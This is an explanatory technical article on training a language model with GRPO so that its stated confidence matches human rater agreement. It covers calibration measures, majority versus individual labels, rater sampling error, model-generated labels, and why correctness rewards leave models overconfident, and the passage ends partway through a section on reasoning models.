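# Using GRPO to train a language model's stated confidence to match human agreement

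## What is being trained, and how does GRPO train it?

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to state a probability that matches human agreement, which is the share of people who would make a given judgement, such as preferring one answer to another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

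For example, a user asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting, and two chatbots give answers A and B. Ten people read both, and seven prefer B. The model being trained sees the question and both answers and has to write the probability that a rater prefers B. If the ten people are typical of the raters who matter, a good reply is 0.7.

The model's stated confidence, $c$, is the number it writes. The agreement rate, $p$, is the share of the whole rater population that would pick B, which nobody observes directly. A single-rater label, $y$, is one rater's verdict, equal to 1 for B and 0 for A. The averaged label, $\hat p$, is the mean of $m$ such labels, here 7/10. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets up the same task, but its training labels came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model playing various personas rather than from people.

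Most research on confidence, including *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), uses the word to mean a model's own estimate that its answer is correct. On the basil item, however, $c$ is a forecast about people. If a model had overwhelming evidence that raters split evenly, 0.5 would be the right value to write.

### Who wants such a number

Li and colleagues' work is aimed at autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' responses in place of human raters. Developers use them to evaluate chatbots and to supply the reward when training new ones. Most autoraters learn from single verdicts, so they give the same output ("B is better") whether human raters split 51–49 or agree unanimously, and whatever the developer builds on them doesn't reflect the minority's view.

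Similarly, a content moderation platform might ask a model what share of its reviewers would call a comment abusive, then remove comments at 0.9 and above, leave up those at 0.1 and below, and send the rest to a person. A comment that 70% of reviewers would call abusive should go to a person, but if the model writes 0.95, the platform removes it without human review. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure for questions with one right answer. Downstream systems route answers by stated confidence, so a confidently wrong answer gets past the filter meant to catch it.

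Deciding when to defer can require less than matching human agreement. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also trains with GRPO, but its reward needs only a correctness check and a confidence score that ranks the responses. The moderation rule above needs more than a ranking, because its cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1 make sense only if the stated confidences match actual rates of human agreement.

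### Stated confidence and the alternatives

Early work on stated confidence used arithmetic questions. The prompts in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) pair each question and answer with a line such as "Confidence: 44%", and the model fills in the last confidence.

There are two other common ways to get a confidence number out of a model. One is to look at its token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For the basil item, a developer can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. The other way is repeated sampling, where the developer asks for a verdict thirty times and counts how often the model picks B. There are also hybrids, such as one in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*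 (2026) that takes a weighted average over the digits the model might have written in the confidence slot.

Token probabilities and repeated sampling have no built-in connection to what people think. A model that reliably favours B will pick it thirty times out of thirty, even if three raters in ten disagree. But asking an untrained model to state its confidence does no better. Li and colleagues compared all three methods on the open model Gemma-2-9B before any training, using the average of ten Gemini labels per item as the target. The mean squared error was 0.126 for stated confidence, 0.122 for thirty samples and 0.116 for token probabilities. All three correspond to a typical error of around 0.35, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

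For questions with a right answer, studies differ on which method is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites conflicting studies and shows that the ranking can change with how one measures calibration, even when the answers are identical.

Stated confidence is practical because it takes a single pass through the model, it can follow written reasoning, and anyone can read it. But on mathematics and code, Fan and colleagues found that stated confidence clusters on a few values, which right and wrong answers share, and that training the confidence explicitly did not spread it out.

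### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Stated confidence is calibrated when, among the items on which the model writes $c$, a randomly drawn rater prefers B a fraction $c$ of the time. For example, if we draw one rater for each item marked 0.7, about 70% of those raters should prefer B.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. The standard recipe, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), sorts predictions into bins of equal width and compares two averages inside each bin $B_k$: the mean stated confidence $\bar c_k$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_k$. With $N$ items in all,

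$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_k-\bar c_k\bigr|.$$

Say there are twenty items with one rater each. On ten of them the model writes 0.9, and seven of the ten raters prefer B, so the gap is 0.2. On the other ten it writes 0.6, and six raters prefer B, so there is no gap. The ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of zero, or 0.10.

A model that writes $p$ on every item is calibrated, but a model can also get a low ECE without writing $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest. A model that writes 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero, because raters prefer B half the time overall, but its answers are useless for telling the items apart.

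The Brier score, the mean of $(c-y)^2$, catches this. Lower is better. In the example just given, the model that always writes 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that writes the true rates scores 0.09. On the basil item, with its seven labels of 1 and three of 0:

- writing 0.7 scores $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$;
- writing 0.5 scores 0.25;
- writing 0.95 scores about 0.27.

So the overconfident number scores worse than a stated confidence of 0.5 would. Even the best number scores 0.21, because the raters disagree and no single value can match them all. A scoring rule is called proper when the true rate gets the best expected score, as it does here.

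The results of these formulas depend on which labels go into them. Li and colleagues followed convention and computed ECE and Brier score against the majority verdict from each set of votes. On the basil item, that verdict is B. A model that writes 0.7 there, and on every item like it, matches the raters exactly but still shows a calibration gap of 0.3. The mean squared error between $c$ and $\hat p$, which they also report, measures more directly how well the model matches agreement.

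### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response, $\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities, where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the response and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. Because the model samples from these probabilities, it can state a confidence of 0.6 on one try and 0.8 on the next for the same prompt.

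A reward is a single number that scores a finished response. For the basil item, a short program finds the probability $c$ in the model's text and compares it with a label $y$. Li and colleagues used the Brier reward, $r = 1-(c-y)^2$, and gave a reward of zero if the program could not find a number.

Training then looks for weights that raise the average reward, $J(\theta)$. Nobody can enumerate every possible response, so policy-gradient methods estimate the right direction from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the identity that makes this possible:

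$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\bigr].$$

The algorithm samples a response, computes which small change to the weights would make that response more likely, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward.

Using the raw reward makes the gradient estimate noisy. The Brier reward is never negative, so every sampled response is pushed up, with good responses pushed up more. To reduce the noise, we subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model typically earns on the prompt. This doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

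The update changes how likely the model is to write "0.7" after a prompt like this one, rather than sliding an estimate up or down a scale. Fan and colleagues stress that a sampled numeral cannot be differentiated, so the calibration signal reaches the model only as a score for text it has already written. A number that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however good it would have been.

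### GRPO, step by step

GRPO was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training an open model to do mathematics. The method's main idea is a baseline that takes little compute, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

A round begins with the current model, held fixed as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writing $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and Li and colleagues used 32. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used only 4 when they trained a model to predict the outcomes of gene-perturbation experiments. Each response then gets its reward $r_i$. The group-relative advantage is that reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, and standard GRPO goes on to divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

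$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose $G=4$ and the responses to the basil item state 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The item's only label in the training data is from a rater who preferred B, so $y=1$. The four Brier rewards then have mean $\mu=0.8725$ and standard deviation $\sigma\approx0.0884$.

| Stated confidence | Reward $r_i$ | $r_i-\mu$ | $A_i$ |
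|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.1225 | −1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.0325 | −0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | +0.0375 | +0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.1175 | +1.33 |

The response that said 0.9 gets the strongest push, even though 0.7 is the better answer, because the rate of agreement can't be determined from one rater's label. If the label had come from one of the three people who preferred A, the order would have flipped, with 0.5 on top and 0.9 penalized heavily. Averaging $r_i-\mu$ over all ten raters, the three who preferred A and the seven who didn't, gives 0.7 the highest value, at +0.0225. The 0.6 response gets +0.0125, and 0.5 and 0.9 tie at −0.0175. When a data set has only one label per item, the averaging has to happen across many similar items. These results are for the column that isn't divided by $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each label counts in the average, and Bereket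 and Leskovec traced severe overconfidence to this division.

The last step is the clipped update. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, including any reasoning that came before the number. For each token, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be its probability under the weights now being adjusted, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Training maximises the average, over tokens and responses, of

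$$\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr).$$

The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much based on one batch. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the numeral "0.7" were a single token with probability 0.30, a positive advantage would stop pushing its probability up once it reached 0.36. A numeral with a negative advantage that started at 0.10 would get no further push below 0.08. The model then samples a new group and the process repeats. GRPO as first published also subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, so that training for reward does not make its writing incoherent.

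If the stated number is the same in all $G$ responses, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes only that penalty. This is a realistic worry because stated numbers bunch together.

### Relatives that set the baseline differently

GRPO took its clipped update from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO's baseline comes from a second trained network, usually called the critic or value model, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. The critic is hard to train well because the reward usually arrives only at the final token. It is also typically about as large as the model being trained, and PPO can require up to four models in memory at once (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024, *Back to Basics*).

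REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues advocated as a simpler method for learning from human preferences, uses no critic and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. For the response with a stated confidence of 0.9, the baseline is the mean of 0.75, 0.84 and 0.91, or 0.833, and the advantage is 0.157. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the response, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this makes the gradient estimate unbiased. In practice, RLOO differs little from subtracting the full group mean, because its advantages are the $r_i-\mu$ column multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, and so favour the same responses in the same proportions.

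Some versions of GRPO skip the division by $\sigma$ and use $r_i-\mu$ directly. The best known is Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also stops averaging over each response's length. It drops $\sigma$ because dividing by it gives extra influence to questions that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe several popular methods as different ways of handling $\sigma$. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not use it, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

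Some results on mathematics support dividing by the standard deviation. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this division reached 58.3% on a set of competition problems, against 54.1% for plain REINFORCE without it. Those problems have one right answer and a right-or-wrong reward, whereas a Brier reward is continuous. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops the division because, with a continuous reward, it can amplify tiny differences. Four responses of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 to the basil item would get advantages from about −1.4 to +1.4, as wide a spread as for the group in the table, whose responses ranged from 0.5 to 0.9.

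## Which human agreement should the confidence match?

GRPO and related methods train the model's stated confidence to match whatever labels the developer uses in the reward. For the basil item, where seven of ten raters prefer answer B, developers could choose among at least four kinds of label, and the target confidence depends on which kind they choose.

### Four targets for one item

So far the target has been the share of raters who prefer B. The model is predicting whether a randomly drawn rater picks B, an event defined before the model writes anything. If the ten raters are typical, the correct confidence is 0.7, however the model judges the two answers.

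Alternatively, the model can first pick A or B, then state as its confidence the chance that a new rater would agree with its choice. The correct confidence is 0.7 if the model picked B and 0.3 if it picked A.

The majority label for each item is 0 or 1, here 1 for B. The right confidence in it depends on the size of the panel. If $p=0.7$, a panel of three favours B with probability $0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3\approx0.78$, and a panel of 101 does so almost every time. So if the labels come from large panels, even a model with an exact estimate of the agreement rate should still state a confidence close to 1.

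Objective correctness is also different from human agreement. If a kitchen trial showed that the method in answer A keeps basil fresh for longer, the seven people who preferred B would be wrong about which answer gives better advice.

| What the confidence refers to | Right number for the basil item |
|---|---|
| A random rater prefers B | 0.7 |
| A random rater agrees with the model's verdict | 0.7 if the verdict is B, 0.3 if it is A |
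| The majority of a panel prefers B | about 0.78 for three raters, nearly 1 for 101 |
| B gives the better advice | depends on the evidence about basil, not on the votes |

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used own-verdict confidence so that a model judge would keep its verdict when people would probably agree with it and otherwise pass the item to a stronger model. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of the human raters, so their target combines the second and third rows of the table. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority 72.4% of the time, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.215, nearly all of it from overconfidence. They reduced the ECE to 0.095 by showing the model sample judgements from five different raters in turn and averaging its predictions.

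Because of this overconfidence, filtering verdicts by the model's own confidence often misses the intended level of agreement. In a test on summaries, the same researchers aimed for 90% agreement with people. When they took GPT-4's confidence at face value and kept only the verdicts above 0.9, they reached that level in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. They raised the share of successful splits to 90.8% by choosing the cut-offs from 500 human-labelled examples and passing uncertain items up a chain of three models, but this left 44% of the items unjudged. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated raters with a trained confidence estimator and reports higher success rates on four datasets.

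GRPO compares responses within a group, so it matters whether the confidence refers to a fixed event or to the model's own verdict. With a fixed event, all $G$ responses forecast the same thing, so a higher expected reward means a better forecast. When each response instead gives confidence in its own verdict, one might give "B, 0.7" and another "A, 0.3". If 70% of people choose B and 30% choose A, both responses are calibrated and earn an expected Brier reward of 0.79, even though most people would reject the second verdict. A developer who also wants good verdicts has to reward them separately.

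Researchers are often unclear about which target they mean. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that some researchers interpret a model's probabilities as the chance that it is right, and others as the share of people who would choose each label. An even split could then mean either that people disagree or that the prediction is unreliable. Baan and colleagues recommend using the predicted distribution to represent human variation and building a separate signal for the model's own errors.

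The benchmark *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people's and models' confidence matches whether their answers are correct. In it, 17 human trivia teams and three language models competed on 243 questions whose clues get gradually easier. A good player answers as early as possible, but only when confident. The human teams were generally better calibrated than the models, which often answered too early and wrongly. These results don't show whether the models could predict how many people would give a particular answer.

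### Why majority labels give the wrong number

When a dataset has several raters per item, standard practice is to keep only the majority label. The previous section showed one item where this gives a model a calibration gap of 0.3 even though it matches the raters exactly. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) raise a general objection to measuring calibration against majority labels when raters disagree.

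The argument uses an oracle, an imaginary classifier whose stated probabilities exactly match the split of human votes on every item. It should count as perfectly calibrated under any reasonable measure. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. To score well, the oracle would have to overstate how much people agree.

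They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its creators picked items on which a smaller panel had already disagreed. On one part of the data, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier that gets 74% of the majority labels right, had an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle represents human opinion perfectly.

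Temperature scaling, the usual repair, made the ranking even more misleading. It divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes all its predictions softer or sharper. Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. Baan and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the predicted and human shares, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other ($|c-p|$ with two options). Scaling reduced the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before had a nearly perfect match.

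Calibrating to majority labels can make a model's confidence match human agreement less closely. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and one ambiguous group. On each ambiguous point, 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another, and the majority label is the same throughout the group. Temperature scaling to the majority labels reduced ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE measured against randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling made the model more confident on all points because the majority labels leave out the 30% who disagreed.

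The same team found a similar pattern on ChaosNLI. After they fitted the temperature to majority labels, RoBERTa-Large had an ECE of 10.55% against individual raters. Fitting it to one randomly chosen rater's label per item gave 2.82%, about as good as the 3.22% from using all the votes. Both kinds of label are a single 0 or 1, but across many items like the basil one, the random raters' labels average 0.7 and the majority labels average 1. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, with an ECE of 11.55%.

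These experiments adjusted classifiers that were already trained and did not use reinforcement learning, but the point about the target also applies to it, because a reward based on majority labels favours confidently predicting the majority label. The choice of target also affects claims about how good model judges are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studies judgements of code summaries and commit messages, finds that when human raters disagree, scoring against pooled labels often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people.

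### Measuring the match item by item

Replacing majority labels with individual ones corrects the target, but a model that always states the average agreement rate still gets a perfect ECE. For example, if a test set has equal numbers of items with $p$ equal to 0.95, 0.7 and 0.45, a model that always states 0.7 has an expected calibration gap of zero.

Measures that compare $c$ with the agreement rate on each item expose this. For a single item, the expected Brier score over raters splits into two parts:

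$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr]=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The model can reduce only the first part. The second comes from disagreement among the raters and is 0.21 on the basil item. Comparing $c$ with $\hat p$ instead of one label removes most of the second part. In the example with three kinds of item, a model that always writes 0.7 has a mean squared error of about 0.042 against the true rates, while a model that writes the true rates has zero.

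It also helps to check the correlation between $c$ and $\hat p$ across items, which is undefined for a model that always writes the same number. Correlation alone isn't enough either. A model that writes 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 for the three kinds of item ranks them perfectly, but its squared error is 0.092, more than twice that of the constant model. A developer could fix this by rescaling the model's numbers, whereas rescaling can't make the constant model distinguish between items.

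One can also correlate the model's uncertainty with the raters', for example by comparing $c(1-c)$ with $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This directly tests whether the model is uncertain where people disagree, but it ignores which answer each favours. On the basil item, a model that writes 0.3 has the right amount of uncertainty but favours the wrong answer. Baan and colleagues note the same limitation in their 2022 measure of entropy, which also expresses how divided a set of votes is.

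### How many raters it takes

In practice these comparisons rely on $\hat p$, which varies with the particular raters in the sample. If a developer draws $m$ raters independently from the population, the standard error of the averaged label is

$$\text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

| True agreement rate | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
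| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With ten raters, the 7/10 on the basil item is compatible with a true rate from about 0.45 to 0.9. With three raters, the average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If three people in ten hold the minority view, a panel of three would still be unanimous 37% of the time. A developer who kept only unanimous items as "clear cases" would therefore include many on which people disagree.

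Sampling error also inflates the measured squared error. If the model hasn't seen the votes, the expected value of $(c-\hat p)^2$ is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)/m$. A perfect model tested on items like the basil one would score 0.07 with three raters, 0.021 with ten and 0.0021 with a hundred. Subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(m-1)$ from each item's squared error removes the excess on average. With this correction and enough items, even two or three raters per item can give a fair estimate of a model's overall error, but they can't show which items it got wrong.

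Another approach is to measure how well a small sample of people would do. For each ChaosNLI item, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes and treated their shares as a forecast. They did this twice, and the two distributions of errors were nearly identical. RoBERTa's errors were distributed very differently and were much larger, both before and after temperature scaling, so the gap was far too big to attribute to sampling.

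### Whose agreement?

More raters reduce the sampling error only for the population the developer samples from. Suppose 90% of keen cooks prefer answer B, which is long and detailed, and 50% of everyone else does. In a population with equal numbers of each, $p=0.7$. If one rater in five is a keen cook, $p=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=0.58$. Both figures are correct for their own population, but neither gives the preference rate among keen cooks or among everyone else. A model trained on the first population and used in the second will look overconfident, even if it learned its target perfectly.

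The choice is therefore partly a decision about whose judgment should count. A moderation platform might want the view of its trained reviewers, its users, or the people a comment targets. Agreement also depends on the instructions, because raters who give a personal opinion will disagree more than raters who apply a written policy. If the model has to predict agreement for several populations, each prompt should name the relevant one, and the training data needs labels from all of them.

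Language models often have trouble predicting how a specific group of people will answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how groups had answered survey questions. Five leading models of the time all did worse when the prompt specified a demographic group than when it described the general population. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice, the largest drop, and by only about 1 point for groups defined by gender. These drops are probably near the upper end of the range, because *SimBench* picked questions on which groups differ a lot.

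High agreement doesn't show that a judgement is true, either. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) gives the example of someone who is asked to write a 7 but produces a figure that most people read as a 1. A model that writes 0.9 for "people will see a 1" predicts the readers well, but 0.9 would be far too high as the probability that the writer meant a 1. Similarly, most raters may agree that a fluent chatbot answer is correct because few of them notice its error.

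When raters disagree, what the developer should do depends on the reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of real user requests, each with two chatbot answers and three to five human ratings. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the answer pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and noted the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair.

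Length was the most common reason for disagreement between raters, at 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, for instance, one chatbot wrote 356 words and the other 53. About a fifth of the disagreements involved a request that people could reasonably read in more than one way. Errors in the answers, which some raters might miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to individual preferences, not to mistakes by the raters.

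If a request is ambiguous, its agreement rate mixes answers to different questions, and a clearer prompt may reduce the disagreement. Disagreements about taste or values remain even when people read carefully. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions of this kind in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, along with moral dilemmas, disputed causes and unsolved scientific problems. They found that models that give balanced answers to such questions in conversation tend to take a side when acting as judges.

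Carelessness is the only source of disagreement that a model should not learn. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of raters click at random between two options, a true agreement rate of $p$ is measured as $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/2$. With 20% random clicking, a true rate of 0.95 is measured as 0.86. Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't fix this, because the average converges to 0.86. Attention checks help, but a developer can't remove everyone who disagrees with the majority, since that would also discard raters who sincerely hold the minority view.

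### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Labels from many people are expensive. A language model can produce them instead, as Gemini did for Li and colleagues, but the evidence on whether such labels resemble human ones is discouraging, particularly for contested items.

Pavlovic and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, using images of handwritten digits. One of their datasets blends two digits in each artificial image and takes its label probabilities from an image classifier. They asked 480 people to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits, and collected about six sets of answers per image. The human majority differed from the original label on about 33% of the artificial images, compared with about 3% of the ordinary handwritten digits they also relabelled.

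They then trained small neural networks on the artificial images with three kinds of label: the classifier's probabilities, the human majority, and soft labels, which here means the averaged human answers. They measured the mismatch with people by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model's probabilities equal the human shares and grows as they move apart. On images that people disagreed about, the results for the strongest of the three networks were:

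| Training labels | Divergence from human shares | Accuracy against human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 1.61 | 56% |
| Human majority | 0.91 | 61% |
| Averaged human labels | 0.48 | 65% |

Replacing the classifier's probabilities with the human majority corrects labels that people would reject, and using the averaged labels instead of the majority adds information about how divided people are. Both steps helped. In a second network, the correlation between the model's confidence and the share of people who were unsure was −0.72 after training on the averaged labels, −0.38 after training on the majority, and −0.10 after training on the classifier's probabilities, so the classifier's probabilities expressed uncertainty, but about the wrong items.

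The simple images make the experiment clean but also limit how far it generalises. Judging blurry digits doesn't involve taste or values, the networks were tiny, and the synthetic labels came from an image classifier rather than a large language model. The experiment shows that a model's probabilities can be a poor substitute for human disagreement, but not how poor a substitute Gemini's probabilities would be when people disagree about chatbot answers.

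Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested language models on questions closer to those a chatbot might get. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. To reduce the chance that models would recognise the posts from their training data, they had a model rewrite them and dropped every post it could still trace to the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, or 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, they asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as humans had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from humans.

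The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel that pooled different models. Models matched people well where people nearly all agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel, because the models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Sampling error with 32 judgements a side could explain a gap of at most 0.1. The dilemmas are spread uniformly from evenly split to unanimous, so answering 0.5 to all of them would also give an average gap of about 0.25, with larger gaps than the models had on clear cases and smaller gaps on divided ones.

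Giving the model a different set of values for each reply, such as honesty or compassion, reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08. These values were drawn from those that commenters had cited on similar topics. Asking the models to reply as people of various ages and genders did not help. The gain from using values is substantial, but the method relies on thousands of existing human explanations, and those come from Reddit users who chose to comment.

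However, Russo and colleagues measured the models by repeated sampling. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that this method can understate what a model knows. They told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, replies from GPT-4o in 100 personas had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking it once for the whole distribution reduced the distance to 0.22.

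A stated confidence is a description of this kind, so the moral dilemma results probably overstate how far off a model's stated numbers would be. They apply more directly to developers who generate labels by collecting one verdict at a time from a model. But a distance of 0.22 is still large, and models also have trouble describing divided opinion. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, asking the chat models to write out the percentages. On their scale, where zero is no better than giving every option the same probability, the best model scored 40.8 and ten scored below zero. Compared with the raw models they were built from, chat models scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people agree and lower on those where people are most divided. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer ones may well do better.

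Agreement among several models doesn't show that their labels can replace human votes either. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On overall quality, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people. A developer who wants to use model labels should therefore check them against human votes on the disputed items, because almost any substitute will look good on a test set of mostly easy cases.

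## Why do ordinary training rewards leave models overconfident about agreement?

Russo and colleagues found that language models often give the same verdict nearly every time on moral dilemmas that split people almost evenly. Two common kinds of training reward help explain this. One gives credit for the accepted answer, whatever confidence the model states. The other gives credit for responses that people like, and confident wording can make a response more likeable.

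### A reward for the accepted answer ignores the split

Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often using GRPO, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A developer could train a model on human judgements in the same way, with a reward of 1 when the model's verdict matches a rater's label and 0 when it doesn't.

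Suppose the model picks B on the basil item with probability $q$. Seven raters in ten prefer B, so the expected reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q,$$

which keeps rising until $q=1$. A model that picks B 70% of the time, as the raters do, earns 0.58 on average. One that always picks B earns 0.70.

The stated confidence doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a group's four responses are "B, 0.6", "B, 0.7", "B, 0.95" and "A, 0.6", where each number is the model's confidence in its own verdict, and the rater preferred B. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each of the first three responses an advantage of about +0.58 and the last one −1.73, which reinforces the response with 0.95 confidence as strongly as the one with 0.7.

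GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model slows the move towards B but doesn't aim for the human split. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses training with such a penalty. If $\beta$ is its strength, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(o\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model picks B 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, so training multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model picks B 99% of the time. Even with a very strong penalty, $\beta=1$, it picks B 78% of the time.

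All responses with verdict B earn the same reward, so under the same formula the ideal policy keeps writing 0.7 and 0.95 in the same proportions as before. A model that starts out overconfident therefore stays overconfident. Real models can't match the ideal policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that training with a weak penalty then tends to concentrate them on a few of the rewarded outputs. Because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, it doesn't favor outputs whose confidence is accurate.

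*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. Abdominal pain and fever might come from appendicitis or a kidney stone, but a model trained to give one correct answer tends to repeat the more likely diagnosis. A common remedy, covered in a later section, adds a Brier term to the reward for correctness.

### Do reasoning models predict disagreement less well?

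*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR models are worse at predicting how raters split. It compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in its series with models built on the same bases but trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward comes from a second network, called a reward model, that learns from human preferences to score responses. The RLHF models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought.

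The study covered three tasks: detecting hate speech, recognising emotions in online posts, and choosing between chatbot answers. The emotion data supplied three yes-or-no questions, making five datasets. The researchers tested 60 setups, combining the three reasoning settings with five model sizes, two ways of getting a percentage from the model, and prompts with or without worked examples.

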